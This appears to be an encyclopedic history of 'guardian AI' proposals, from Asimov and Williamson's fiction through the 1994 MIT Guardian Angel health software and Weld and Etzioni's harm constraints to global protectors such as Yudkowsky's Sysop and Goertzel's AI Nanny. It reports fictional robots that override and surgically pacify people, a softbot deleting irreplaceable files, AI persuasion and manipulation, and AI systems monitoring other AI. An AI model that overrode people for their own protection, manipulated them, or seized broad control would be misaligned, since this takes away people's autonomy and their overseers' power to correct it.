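# AI Guardians and Defensive AI Assistants: A History of the Proposals

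## What a guardian AI is and how the proposals differ

A guardian AI is an artificial intelligence system designed to protect people from harm, either by watching over the person who uses it or by monitoring other AI systems. Researchers have proposed such systems since the 1990s, for purposes ranging from managing a child's diabetes to delaying the arrival of superhuman machines. The names vary (guardian angel, AI nanny, AI guardian, defensive AI), and authors sometimes use the same name for quite different things. The idea is older than the proposals, and two science fiction writers in the 1940s shaped much of what people have since hoped and feared from it.

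### Two stories from the 1940s

Tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its creator, Isaac Asimov began writing about robots in 1940. Clarke (1993) recounts in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that Asimov and the editor John W. Campbell worked out three rules that year, which would be built into the brain of every robot in the stories. The rules first appeared in the story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to ...". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to preserve itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

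The First Law's clause about inaction makes protection a duty, since a robot that did nothing would satisfy a rule that only forbade injuring people. Because the First Law outranks the Second, the robot owes that duty even to people who order it to stop. The plot of "Runaround" depends on how the laws are ranked. A robot sent to fetch selenium on Mercury goes round in circles, caught between obeying its order and saving itself from a toxic gas. Its two human companions break the loop by risking their own lives, which triggers the First Law. Even a simple rescue takes judgement, as Clarke points out with Asimov's first robot story, in which a robot knocks the breath out of a small girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor and so has to weigh a small harm against a much greater one.

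Jack Williamson took up the same duty in "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a competitor has opened nearby. The competitor's "humanoids", run by a single brain on a distant planet, follow the Prime Directive "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One of them asks Underhill to sign over his business and explains that people no longer need to care for themselves. Another, filling in for the police, pulls him over for running a stop light. Rather than punish him, it tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel. One of Underhill's salesmen telephones to resign because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work.

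*Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006), an essay comparing the two writers, lists some of the humanoids' prohibitions. Underhill's wife may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. When people find this protection unbearable, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the impulse to rebel. In a passage that Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands* reprints, a terrified Underhill assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy so that it will not operate on him. He ends the story sitting with folded hands because the machines have left him nothing to do.

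Stoddard mainly observes that Asimov and Williamson start from nearly the same rule. Asimov thought it could make life better. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, computers under the Three Laws plan the world economy and quietly weaken the executives who oppose them, mildly harming a few people for the good of humanity. Asimov treats this arrangement as desirable. Stoddard reads the contrast between the two writers politically. In his reading, the machines represent the planned economy, as its supporters saw it in Asimov's work and as its opponents saw it in Williamson's.

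A less political reading concerns the word "harm". In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell considers a robot that looks after an old person. He thinks the First Law works well enough if the robot's main goal is to keep that person safe, but not if the goal is to let them go on living independently, because a competent adult can rationally prefer the risk of a fall to constant monitoring. A robot that let its owner set off on a steep walk would respect that decision but break the First Law. Asimov's wording doesn't specify who decides what counts as harm or how far a machine may go to prevent it, so each later proposal has had to supply its own answers.

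### What sets a guardian apart

A guardian AI keeps watch and warns its user or intervenes without being asked, while an ordinary assistant waits for a request. *Guardian Angel* (Szolovits, Doyle and colleagues, 1994), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology plan for software that would look after a patient's health over a lifetime, already made this distinction by calling for "an active process" rather than a passive store of records. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on tools for better decisions, similarly contrasts an angel on the shoulder with an angel in the pocket that does nothing until its owner calls on it. Guardians and assistants do different jobs but can use the same technology. A chatbot acts as an assistant when it answers a user who asks whether a contract looks fair, and as a guardian when it is set to read every contract that arrives and object to a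 bad clause before the user signs.

A safe AI, by contrast, is a system that avoids doing harm itself. A chatbot that refuses to write a fraudulent email is safe in that respect, but its refusal doesn't protect anyone from a fraudulent email already in their inbox. Safety corresponds to the first half of Asimov's First Law and guardianship to the second. A system can have either property without the other. Williamson's humanoids, for example, guard people tirelessly but are not safe.

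Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and his son Oren, a computer scientist, named the form of guardian that watches other machines. Their paper *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016) proposed "AI Guardians" that would oversee operational systems, their term for the AI that does the actual work, such as driving a car. The guardian would monitor the car's software, and passengers and pedestrians would benefit indirectly. The two forms can overlap. *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes a personal model, made to share one user's values, that would screen incoming messages for sophisticated attacks. It would serve a single person, but much of what it inspected would come from other AI systems.

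### Language models, misalignment and manipulation

Most of the recent proposals rely on language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its makers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Since people can put most problems into words, the same model can help with a tax form and check another program's output. Its makers shape its behaviour through examples and rewards rather than by writing in explicit rules like Asimov's First Law, and they find out what it will do largely by testing it.

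An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Misalignment differs from a breakdown, in which the machine fails at its task, and from misuse, in which a person directs a working machine towards a bad end. The humanoids, for example, work flawlessly and nobody is misusing them, but their inventor, the Underhills' lodger, has spent decades fleeing them and is trying to shut them down. A misaligned system may be the danger a guardian AI watches for, and the guardian may itself be misaligned.

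Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Informing gives them facts and reasons that they can check, weigh and reject. A bank that tells a customer how a common fraud works is informing her, while a caller who says her account will close in ten minutes unless she acts now is manipulating her. Even a true message can be manipulative if it persuades through flattery or panic. Skill at persuasion does not distinguish the two either. In *Import AI 414*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes an experiment in which language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in particular, outdid humans at leading people to both correct and false answers. Clark put the result under the heading of "superpersuasion", a word more often used for a still hypothetical ability to change minds far better than the most skilled humans can.

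A protective motive does not prevent an AI from manipulating people. Clarke cites the case of a mind-reading robot that concludes a hurtful truth would count as an injury under the First Law, so it tells people what they want to hear. Forethought uses the term "fallen angels" for systems that closely resemble its guardian angels but constrain or manipulate people's choices instead of informing them.

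### Five questions that sort the proposals

Two guardian AIs with the same name can differ in five ways: whom they serve, what threat they guard against, whether they may only warn or also act, how capable they must be compared with the threat, and who checks them.

The proposals differ on whom a guardian serves, from one patient to the whole of humanity, with companies, courts and governments in between. The Etzionis describe some guardians that would work for a machine's owners and users, others that would work for law enforcement, and an "ethics bot" that would follow the individual user's moral preferences even where the manufacturer or the government preferred something else. Asimov's stories also vary on whom a robot should put first. In one, a robot tells a human that it must put his safety before another person's, while in another, robots may not rank human beings at all. Clarke also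 notes the importance of how "human" is defined, because whoever writes that definition into the robots decides whom the First Law protects.

The proposals differ in the threat they address, which may be an illness, a swindler, a faulty machine or the user's own impulses. Forethought's guardian angel would notice that someone is about to send an angry email and suggest waiting. At the other extreme, Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, asked whether people should build a guardian to postpone the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. The threat determines what a guardian needs access to, from a user's mailbox to laboratories all over the world.

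There are many steps between warning and acting. Forethought's guardian angel might stay silent, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning or, if the user has chosen this option, tell a trusted outsider. Telling an outsider is hard to classify because it doesn't stop the user from doing anything, but Sorell argues that respecting a competent adult's decision to run a minor risk also means not informing other people about it. Szolovits and colleagues imagined a device that would sound an alarm when a diabetic girl's blood sugar fell dangerously low and, if she did not respond, would contact her parents and then a nurse. Further along the scale, the Etzionis' "enforcer" could suspend a military contractor's security clearance if the contractor ignored repeated warnings about its cyber defences. The humanoids are at the far end of the scale because they take control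 permanently.

How capable a guardian must be depends partly on whether the threat can think. The Etzionis hold that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, so long as that system cannot outwit or short-circuit it. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets a more demanding standard in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects people to face AI systems with superhuman persuasive power, and wants each person to have an AI on their side that is only slightly weaker than the persuader. The nanny Goertzel described in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* would need "mildly superhuman intelligence" and powers of surveillance. But ability alone may not be enough, since Clarke mentions that someone could make a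 robot carry out a harmful order by threatening suicide if it refused. Such a person would not have to be cleverer than the guardian, because the threat exploits its duty to protect.

The more powerful a guardian is, the more it matters who checks it. Users can check a guardian that only warns by ignoring it, at least as long as its warnings inform rather than manipulate. If a guardian can act, somebody must be able to overrule it. The Etzionis want humans to have the final say and every system, including guardians, to have an off switch. A summary entitled *Nanny AI* lists two provisions for the AI nanny, that it should reinterpret its goals when humans prompt it to and that it should hand over control to another AI at a time fixed in advance. Williamson's inventor, by contrast, built the humanoids so that no human, including himself, could tamper with them.

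### The proposals by date

The six proposals below span three decades. In several of them, the threat is an AI system. The most powerful guardian in the table dates from 2011, so what guardians are allowed to do has not expanded steadily over time.

| Year | Proposal | Author or work | Threat | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Guardian Angel | Szolovits and colleagues | Illness and medical error | Monitor, advise and remind the patient; alert family and clinicians |
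| 2011 | AI Nanny | Goertzel | Superhuman AI that arrives before humanity is ready | Keep the world under surveillance; block dangerous technology |
| 2016 | AI Guardians | Etzioni and Etzioni, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* | Operational systems that stray from law or values | Audit, monitor and correct; in rare cases enforce |
| 2025 | Locally running defensive AI | Buterin | Super-persuasive AI, scams and manipulative design | Analyse what the user sees and flag threats |
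| 2026 | Guardian angels | Forethought | The user's own regrettable decisions | Nudge, question and warn; optionally tell a trusted person |
| 2026 | Personalised "digital twin" | *Guardian Angels* | Propaganda and targeted fraud | Screen messages; carry out work on the user's behalf |

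## Software agents that look after one person, from 1994 to today

The Guardian Angel project began as a grant application. In March 1994 the computer scientists Peter Szolovits, Jon Doyle and William Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with the physicians Isaac Kohane and Stephen Pauker, asked ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to fund three years of work on health software that would serve the patient. That May, with funding still uncertain, they published most of the application so that colleagues could criticise the idea. *Guardian Angel* therefore describes a system the team had not yet built, and includes a long worked example of its use.

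### Health software that belongs to the patient

Hospitals designed their record systems for their own convenience, and when a patient moved to a new town or changed doctors, most of the record was in effect lost. The MIT team wanted each patient's own system to hold a complete, lifelong record, with the copies in doctors' offices becoming secondary. Software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf without step-by-step instructions, would work on that record continuously.

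The agents would collect readings from instruments and the patient, track whether a treatment was working, look for side effects and explain a diagnosis in terms the patient could understand. They would also send reminders, negotiate appointments with the hospital's scheduling system and put the patient in touch with other people with the same illness. Patients could adjust their treatment within limits their doctors set.

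The boldest item on the list was "sanity checks" on doctors' diagnoses and treatment plans, covering cost as well as medical sense. A patient on a blood thinner might see a second doctor about an unrelated illness, and that doctor might prescribe a drug that interferes with the first one. No single clinic's records would show the conflict, but software that held the patient's whole history could catch it. In the team's example for high blood pressure, the software should warn against giving a beta-blocker, a common heart drug, to a patient with a history of depression.

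Some of these duties conflict. The researchers cited preliminary evidence that telling patients about a drug's possible side effects makes those side effects markedly more common. Some of the patients they interviewed wanted to know anyway, while others preferred that someone just watch for the side effects. The software would follow each patient's preference, so it would ask some people about symptoms without first explaining why.

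### Abby Kaye and the unanswered alarm

Kohane, who treated children with diabetes, wrote the scenario that shows the system in use. In it, Abby Kaye is fourteen and has had insulin-dependent diabetes for five years. For the last two years, she has measured her own blood sugar and injected her own insulin without direct supervision. Her guardian consists of three linked programs, one on a handheld computer connected to her glucose meter, one on the family's home computer and one on the hospital's system.

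One morning Abby's blood sugar is 180 mg/dl (a healthy reading before breakfast is roughly 70 to 100), and the handheld program detects that it has exceeded 150 on five of the past seven mornings. The program doesn't report this yet, because the remedy would be a larger dose at night and Abby is about to take her morning dose. When she asks how to prepare for a long dance class, it suggests either a double snack with her usual dose or two units less insulin.

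Months later, Abby's average has improved and she decides to bring it down further. The software detects that her readings before lunch and dinner are already falling and suggests a smaller morning dose. It does not offer the snack as an alternative this time, because her diet record shows she is eating too much. Abby does not lower the dose.

The next day at school she feels weak, has cramps and tests herself at eleven o'clock. The meter reads 22 mg/dl, low enough to make a person lose consciousness. The alarm then escalates:

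1. The handheld computer makes a loud noise and asks Abby to drink orange juice or eat fruit or candy.
2. After two minutes without an acknowledgement, it sends a wireless message to the home computer.
3. If that brings no response, it alerts the hospital program as well. Both programs try first to reach her parents and the adults responsible for her at school.
4. If no human being has acknowledged any of these messages, the system pages the diabetes nurse.

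Abby has not passed out. She has found a candy bar but feels too miserable to deal with the device. After three minutes she acknowledges the alarm, and the handheld program sends the others a reassuring note. The nurse later calls Abby's parents to discuss a less ambitious blood sugar target.

In Kohane's scenario, the software treats refused advice very differently from an unanswered alarm. When Abby ignores the suggestion about her dose, it cannot stop the injection and raises no alarm. It calls other people only when she has a dangerous reading and doesn't respond. The software takes her silence as a sign of incapacity, much as doctors may assume that an unconscious patient wants help because she cannot consent. In this case the assumption is wrong, since Abby is awake and has already treated herself. But a missed emergency could kill her, while a false alarm leads only to some worried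 phone calls. The intervention is also mild, since the software only calls people.

That reasoning covers emergencies, but Abby's guardian also shares information that isn't urgent. Every week it sends her readings to her parents' computer under a default setting. When a friend teases her about her weight and she asks the software about dieting, it passes the results to her parents along with an optional shopping list. Later the home computer asks whether she has started to menstruate. Her only consent to all this is that she never changed the default. Parents of a fourteen-year-old have some claim to such information. However, the researchers hoped that everyone would eventually have a guardian, and for an adult a default like this would determine how much relatives learn.

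The researchers planned trials in which the software would have much less freedom than Abby's. Probably five patients with each disease would use it for at least three months. Their doctors would see all its advice and would have to approve any treatment changes before patients received them. Under that rule, a doctor would have had to agree before the handheld program could tell Abby to take two units less before dance class. The researchers acknowledged that they would have to balance such safeguards against speed.

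### Weld and Etzioni's formal treatment of harm

The MIT team could rely on medicine to define harm, since doctors already know that a reading of 22 is dangerous. A program with more general duties needs a more general definition, and Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to supply one in *The First Law of Robotics*. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni were colleagues at the University of Washington, and Etzioni would write the AI Guardians proposal with his father two decades later. Both worked on "softbots", programs that carry out orders on a computer much as a robot does in a building. They wanted to turn Asimov's First Law into something a planner could compute. A planner is a program that takes a goal and a list of available actions and searches for a sequence that achieves the goal.

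In their main example, a user orders a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The softbot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. It has obeyed the order exactly, since the order didn't specify which files mattered.

Their first safeguard, dont-disturb, takes a condition C and forbids the agent to make it false. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the order arrives, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following is true at every step j, for every object to which C could apply:

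If C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ.

The agent is responsible only for damage it does itself. If C requires all of a user's files to be private and one is already public, the agent may not expose any others but need not make that one private. Dont-disturb constraints cannot contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

The second safeguard, restore, is weaker. It applies only to the final state, and it gives way to the goal G that the user has set:

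If C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, or G requires C to be false.

A softbot looking for an old message, for instance, may unpack compressed mail files, but it must compress them again when it finishes. It leaves a file unpacked only if the user's order can't succeed otherwise.

Dont-disturb overrides orders because Weld and Etzioni reserved it for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them, just as Asimov's First Law outranks the Second. Orders override restore because Weld and Etzioni assumed that someone who gives a direct order wants it to take priority over a background wish for tidiness. Under this strict ranking, the planner doesn't have to weigh one harm against another, which keeps the computation manageable but rules out some sensible actions. For example, Asimov's first robot, which knocked the breath out of a girl to save her from a tractor, would have broken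 a dont-disturb constraint against hurting her.

#### Four repairs for a dangerous plan

The softbot's user could have protected the documents with this constraint:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so any file f must either have a copy on backup tape or still exist. Suppose the planner considers deleting a document called paper.tex. Deletion makes the second half false, so the planner determines that the condition will fail unless the document is on tape, which it isn't. The planner has to find a repair before it can add the deletion to its plan.

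- Disavow: the planner may proceed if the damage already existed when the order arrived. That would be the case if paper.tex were already gone, but the file is still there.
- Confront: some actions do damage only in certain circumstances, which the planner can prevent. If a clean-up command erased only unlocked files, for example, the planner could lock paper.tex before running it. A plain deletion has no such condition attached, so this repair fails too.
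- Evade: the planner can find another way to keep the constraint true. Here it copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.
- Refuse: the planner drops the deletion and looks for a different way to free space. If every way would break the constraint, the softbot declines the order.

The softbot must therefore archive the document or leave it alone. Each check is quick, taking time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni had considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world, but in the worst case such an agent must examine every plan to find the best one.

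#### Stopping a human from harming herself

Since doing nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, the definition captures only the first half of Asimov's law. Weld and Etzioni took up the clause about inaction at the end of their paper. They called an agent "vigilant" if it prevents a human from harming herself, and they considered the confirmation message shown before a user deletes all her files a primitive form of vigilance. They suggested adding a name to each constraint. With "self", the constraint binds the agent. With "Sam", the agent also cleans up after Sam and tries to stop him from breaking the rule, and with "everyone", it does this for the whole world.

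They then raised several objections to their own suggestion. The agent does not know what Sam is trying to do or when he has finished, so it may tidy away work in progress. They guessed that users would find vigilance "extremely annoying". An agent that cannot see everything might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to avert. The paper offers a notation for protecting Sam but no rule for when to protect him without being asked.

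Abby's case shows why that missing rule matters. Her own injection and metabolism brought her blood sugar down to 22, so a guardian that stayed silent would have satisfied any dont-disturb constraint. The MIT design avoids Weld and Etzioni's objections mainly because it is narrow. Abby's guardian monitors one person for the effects of one disease, using a meter she already carries, and it has her target blood sugar range.

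### What both designs took for granted

Both groups expected people to write out the knowledge their software would use. The MIT team planned to translate published care protocols into formal procedures, one disease at a time, and acknowledged that building medical programs by hand was difficult. Even with diabetes encoded, the software could not check a plan for another condition until somebody encoded that condition too. Weld and Etzioni's planner likewise needed a description of each action that listed everything it could change.

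Weld and Etzioni explicitly made a second assumption, that the agent's world is fully described. Their agent starts with complete and correct information, only the agent changes anything, and every action has a predictable effect. The MIT team assumed a milder version of this. They expected gaps and errors in patients' data, and proposed recording who took each glucose reading and with what kind of meter. But they also set out to describe in a formal vocabulary all the potentially significant people, institutions, processes and relations in a patient's care, and to list every type of question someone might ask the system.

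The third assumption was that people could list harms in advance. A dont-disturb constraint protects backups only if someone thought to include them. A glucose alarm goes off only at readings that someone has marked as dangerous. The MIT researchers had a better starting point than most, since medicine has long catalogued what goes wrong with people. There is no comparable catalogue of the harm a softbot can do with free access to someone's computer.

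### From guardian to record: PING and Indivo

The MIT project's first obstacle was institutional. In 1995 Szolovits tried to persuade three Boston-area hospitals to share data, but the effort collapsed before it started. Motluk (*Someone to watch over you*, 2000) reports that the hospitals' systems were incompatible and that hospital politics kept anyone from solving the problem. In the 1970s Szolovits had predicted that the United States would have fully computerised and integrated medical records by 1981. He concluded that the project should rely more directly on patients, who at least had an incentive to keep their records together.

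The new version was the Personal Internetworked Notary and Guardian, or PING. In September 2000 Szolovits was about to give "Angels" to 100 newborns in Boston. Each Angel would be an account on a secure computer where parents could read their child's birth details and blood tests. It would eventually provide comments on the child's development too. His first questions included whether parents would find the accounts a nuisance and whether paediatricians would cooperate.

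PING was later renamed Indivo. *Indivo* (Mandl, Simons and colleagues, 2007) lists its deployments, starting with one in 2001 that gave emergency patients with suspected strep throat their test results and advice through their records. The list includes no newborn trial. Most of the engineering the paper describes concerns who may see or add to a record. A patient could hide a laboratory result but not alter it, so that doctors could trust what they did see. If the patient's rule and the institution's rule conflicted, the stricter one usually applied. If the patient had set no rule, the system denied access, whereas Abby's data had gone to her parents when she said nothing.

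Children remained a hard case. When Mandl and colleagues prepared to offer Indivo at Children's Hospital Boston, they found that older minors' rights to consent to their own care varied by medical condition and by state, so no single default for what parents may see could comply with all the rules.

Indivo did keep a small part of the guardian, an engine that sent advice according to fixed rules. *Evaluation of Influenza Prevention in the Workplace* (Bourgeois, Simons and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial of this engine at eight Hewlett Packard sites over the winter of 2005–06. Employees at four sites received messages about influenza, some tailored to their households, while those at the other four received general bulletins on heart health and sun protection. Vaccination rates did not differ between the groups. Among employees who caught a respiratory infection, however, 39 per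 cent of the influenza group stayed home, compared with 14 per cent of the other group.

That is a modest success, but the evidence is limited. The percentages are based on totals of 41 and 35, and participants reported their own behaviour. The records contained only what participants had entered for the study, so the trial provides little evidence about a guardian with access to a full medical history. The recruitment rate may be more informative. Of 3,540 employees, 144 registered, although the company was closing sites and laying people off at the time.

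### Why the first personal health records closed

Large companies then took up the patient-controlled record. *Acceptability of a Personally Controlled Health Record in a Community-Based Setting* names three platforms: Google Health, Microsoft's HealthVault and Dossia, which a group of employers including Walmart, Intel and AT&T built on Indivo. In June 2011 Google (2011) announced that it would retire Google Health in January 2012. Microsoft kept HealthVault running much longer, but decided to close it on 20 November 2019 and delete the data (MedCity News, *Microsoft HealthVault is officially shutting down in November*, 2019).

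Explanations of the failure differ over whether the problem was the data or the demand. In a statement reprinted in UCSF's *Google Pulls the Plug on Google Health* (2011), Google blamed low demand, saying that hardly anyone used the service except technically minded patients, their carers and fitness enthusiasts. *Support for Sustainable Use of Personal Health Records* points to the data, since a record with no link to a hospital depends on users to keep typing in information. *Early Adopters of Apple Health Records at a Large Academic Medical Center* includes both explanations, listing barriers such as poor integration of hospital data, low trust and doubts about whether the records were useful.

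The people now reviving Guardian Angel argue that the obstacles it faced were mainly on the supply side. According to their *Current EHR state* (an EHR is an electronic health record), getting data out of hospitals was slow manual work with no legal guarantee of success, hospitals did not cooperate, and no AI existed to help patients use the data. They conclude that these obstacles are gone.

They have a good case on access to data. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave American patients a right to their electronic records, and many hospitals now support SMART on FHIR, a standard that lets apps read those records. SMART Health IT, the project behind the standard, includes the 1994 report in its list of publications. Apple began offering iPhone users their hospital records in 2018 with 12 health systems, and has since expanded to more than 500.

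It is harder to tell whether people want such a record. A patient-side AI might make one useful to people who never saw the point of it, and the 1994 team had insisted that a passive store of data was not enough. But none of the obstacles that the project lists as removed concerns trust. The programmer Philip Greenspun, who had a small part in starting a health informatics laboratory, came across the old plan at the laboratory's 25th anniversary. In 2019 he wrote in *Business and software blueprint for a personal portable medical record* that there had been "almost no progress" towards any of the plan's goals. By then patients had easier access to their records but still lacked the agents that were supposed to work on them.

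### The 2026 design

The revived project keeps the patient-controlled record but replaces hand-written medical rules, which covered only what someone had entered, with AI models that can converse. Guardian Angel's *Technical overview* divides the reasoning among four components. One looks for trends across years of visits, another writes matching summaries for patient and clinician, a third ties each recommendation to a medical guideline and to evidence in the record, and the last handles messages and alerts. The guideline component addresses the problem that language models can state invented facts fluently. Under the project's rules, the software must suppress any recommendation it cannot support and may not introduce clinical facts from outside the record or a cited source.

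| | 1994 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Care protocols that experts encode for one disease at a time | General AI models, with a citation for every recommendation |
| Location | Handheld device, home computer and hospital system | Cloud, the patient's own device, or both |
| Advice on treatment | Suggests insulin doses directly to the patient | No diagnosis or prescription without a clinician |
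| Check on doctors | "Sanity checks" on diagnoses, treatments and costs | Prompts to consider a test; a log of disagreements |
| Declined advice | Monitoring continues | The software records the refusal and the reasons |
| Emergency contact | Parents and school first, then the nurse | A named clinician, with a fallback |
| Family access | Abby's parents see her readings by default | The patient chooses a delegate, the scope and the duration |

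The newer software should be able to discuss almost any illness, but its designers let it do less on its own. Abby's handheld program could tell her to take two units less. Guardian Angel's published governance rules reserve treatment decisions for clinicians, and when a reading crosses a preset threshold, the software notifies a clinician instead of acting. Liability may be part of the reason. The 1994 team hoped to shield its software suppliers from it by keeping their tools strictly separate from the medical content. The team's successors concede that the law is unsettled when an AI advises a patient with no clinician present.

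The dangers the guardian watches for have also changed. Guardian Angel's *Five scenarios where the same patient meets two systems* contains no emergency like Abby's. In one scenario, a girl's height slips down the growth chart between the ages of six and nine, which can be an early sign of a brain tumour. No clinician sees the decline because her measurements are in three separate record systems. In another, a man of 71 takes 35 per cent fewer steps a day than he did six months earlier, while his resting heart rate slowly rises. The software sends his doctor a one-sentence warning and gives him a prompt for discussion.

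A guardian that may only warn is suited to slow changes, because a person has time to decide what to do. Abby's case was harder because there were only minutes. The 2026 rules provide for urgent alerts, but people still have to choose the thresholds beforehand, so the old problem of listing harms in advance remains where speed matters most. Letting the patient choose who sees the record does not solve Abby's other problem either, since somebody must decide whether a fourteen-year-old can make that choice.

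### What exists so far

Most of the 2026 project is still a plan. The latest entry in Guardian Angel's *A thirty-year project, briefly* has a heading that calls the architecture operational, but the entry then says the system "is being built". The second description fits better with the project's *Concrete ways to contribute, by role*, which invites programmers to help with a reference implementation and seeks money for the first pilot groups of patients. The project has proposed randomised trials for conditions such as childhood growth disorders but has not reported any results. Its *The Pivot Point* therefore relies on argument when it forecasts that within five to ten years patients will carry the record that matters and leave the EHR behind in the hospital.

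Companies have moved faster with parts of the same idea. Axios (2025) reported in August that several venture-backed startups with subscription business models were offering patients an AI advocate in return for access to their medical records. One company, Doctronic, says on a page of CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, that its product gathers a patient's scattered records, points out overdue vaccines and screenings, and answers questions at any hour. These functions cover several of the duties on the 1994 list, but the company's description includes no evidence about patients' health.

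The strongest competitor may be an assistant built into the hospital record. Epic, a leading supplier of such records, has a patient-facing assistant called Emmie. According to Rock Health's *Epic goes APE (Art, Penny, and Emmie)*, 89 per cent of consumers are willing to share health data with their provider, compared with 13 per cent for a health technology company and 7 per cent for a technology company. Rock Health has ties to investors in the industry, but its figures favour hospitals over startups. An assistant inside the hospital's system starts with the data and trust that Google Health never obtained. It is less well placed to perform the sanity checks of 1994, because it would be questioning the plans of doctors who work for its maker's customers.

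## A single AI guardian for all of humanity

A personal guardian can monitor its user's blood sugar, but it can't protect her from an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence created in someone else's laboratory. Since the 1980s, several writers on future technology have argued that such dangers call for a guardian with worldwide reach. They disagree about whether it should think for itself, who should control it and whether its protection should ever end.

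### Drexler's active shields

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) is a book about nanotechnology, the prospect of building things atom by atom with molecular machines. Some of these machines would be able to copy themselves, and one that escaped, or that somebody designed as a weapon, could spread like a disease. Drexler proposed defending against them with active shields, his name for automated or partly automated systems "designed to protect without threatening".

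His simplest example is a defence against nuclear missiles. Devices in space would detect a launch, judge whether it looked like a first strike and, if so, try to destroy the missiles. If the system fired only at massive flights of missiles, nobody could use it to attack or to blockade space. Its designers could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would command it from day to day. People could trust it because of what it was unable to do, so it would not need good judgement. Against self-copying machines, the shield would work more like an immune system.

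Drexler saw no reason why the attacker should have the advantage. Both sides would use similar technology, and the defender would also have prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge. He expected one group of countries to reach the technology first. If its automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they would do a million years of design work in one year. That lead would make the shield strong but also give its builders more power than anyone has ever held. Drexler recognised the danger and called for checks and balances and open institutions, but did not yet know who could enforce them.

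The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later revised the idea to deal with this problem. Its *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes "multipolar" active shields, whose components would monitor one another as well as the public. If one component went rogue, the others would need enough combined force to stop it. A lone protector would be a single point of failure. The more power it had, the harder ambitious people would compete to control it, and even honest controllers could face extortion. Countries that feared a takeover might also attack before the protector was complete.

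### Yudkowsky's Sysop scenario

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky instead favoured a single protector. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out a design for "Friendly AI", a system that would keep its goodwill towards humans while rewriting itself to become vastly more intelligent. He thought such an AI would probably become a Sysop (short for "system operator"), running "one underlying operating system for the Solar System".

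The Sysop would control what people could do with matter, much as an ordinary operating system controls what programs may do with a computer. People could do anything they liked with the matter they owned, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky used this picture to show that an all-powerful guardian need not be meddlesome, though he admitted that it was too human to be a realistic forecast.

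He had two reasons for preferring one guardian to many. Suppose every new superintelligence founded its own community with its own rules. Most might be peaceful, but Yudkowsky compared the process to flipping through a deck of cards, which sooner or later turns up the ace of spades. If each new AI independently has a probability p of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among n of them is:

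1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, the chance is about 63 per cent after 100 AIs and 99 per cent after 500. Strong defences would protect some communities, but they raise his second worry, the "hell polis". A ruler behind unbreakable defences could create and torture countless conscious beings, and no outsider could intervene.

The weakness of the card argument is that the Sysop is itself a card from the deck. Putting it in charge prevents further draws, but if it turns out to be the ace, no other power remains to oppose it. A single guardian is therefore the better choice only if its makers can get it right the first time.

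Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out for itself whether acting as the Sysop would do good, rather than have programmers build the role into it. He listed findings that should make it decide against the role, including that no single entity can be trusted with power. He doubted that one, because he thought evolution had given humans their tendency to abuse power and a designed mind need not share it. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a beneficial superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background and finally vanishes when people no longer need it.

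### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought that nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI and that dangerous technology would arrive before anyone learned how. He therefore proposed a more limited machine, an "AI Nanny", to keep order in the meantime. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

The AI Nanny he sketched in 2011 would exceed human intelligence by roughly as much as humans exceed apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical. It would control a massive force of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. It would choose the actions that it calculated would best serve a set of programmed goals:

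- Avoid changing these goals.
- Avoid rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of useful goods.
- Prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
- Avoid doing anything whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand.
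- Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it has misinterpreted its goals.

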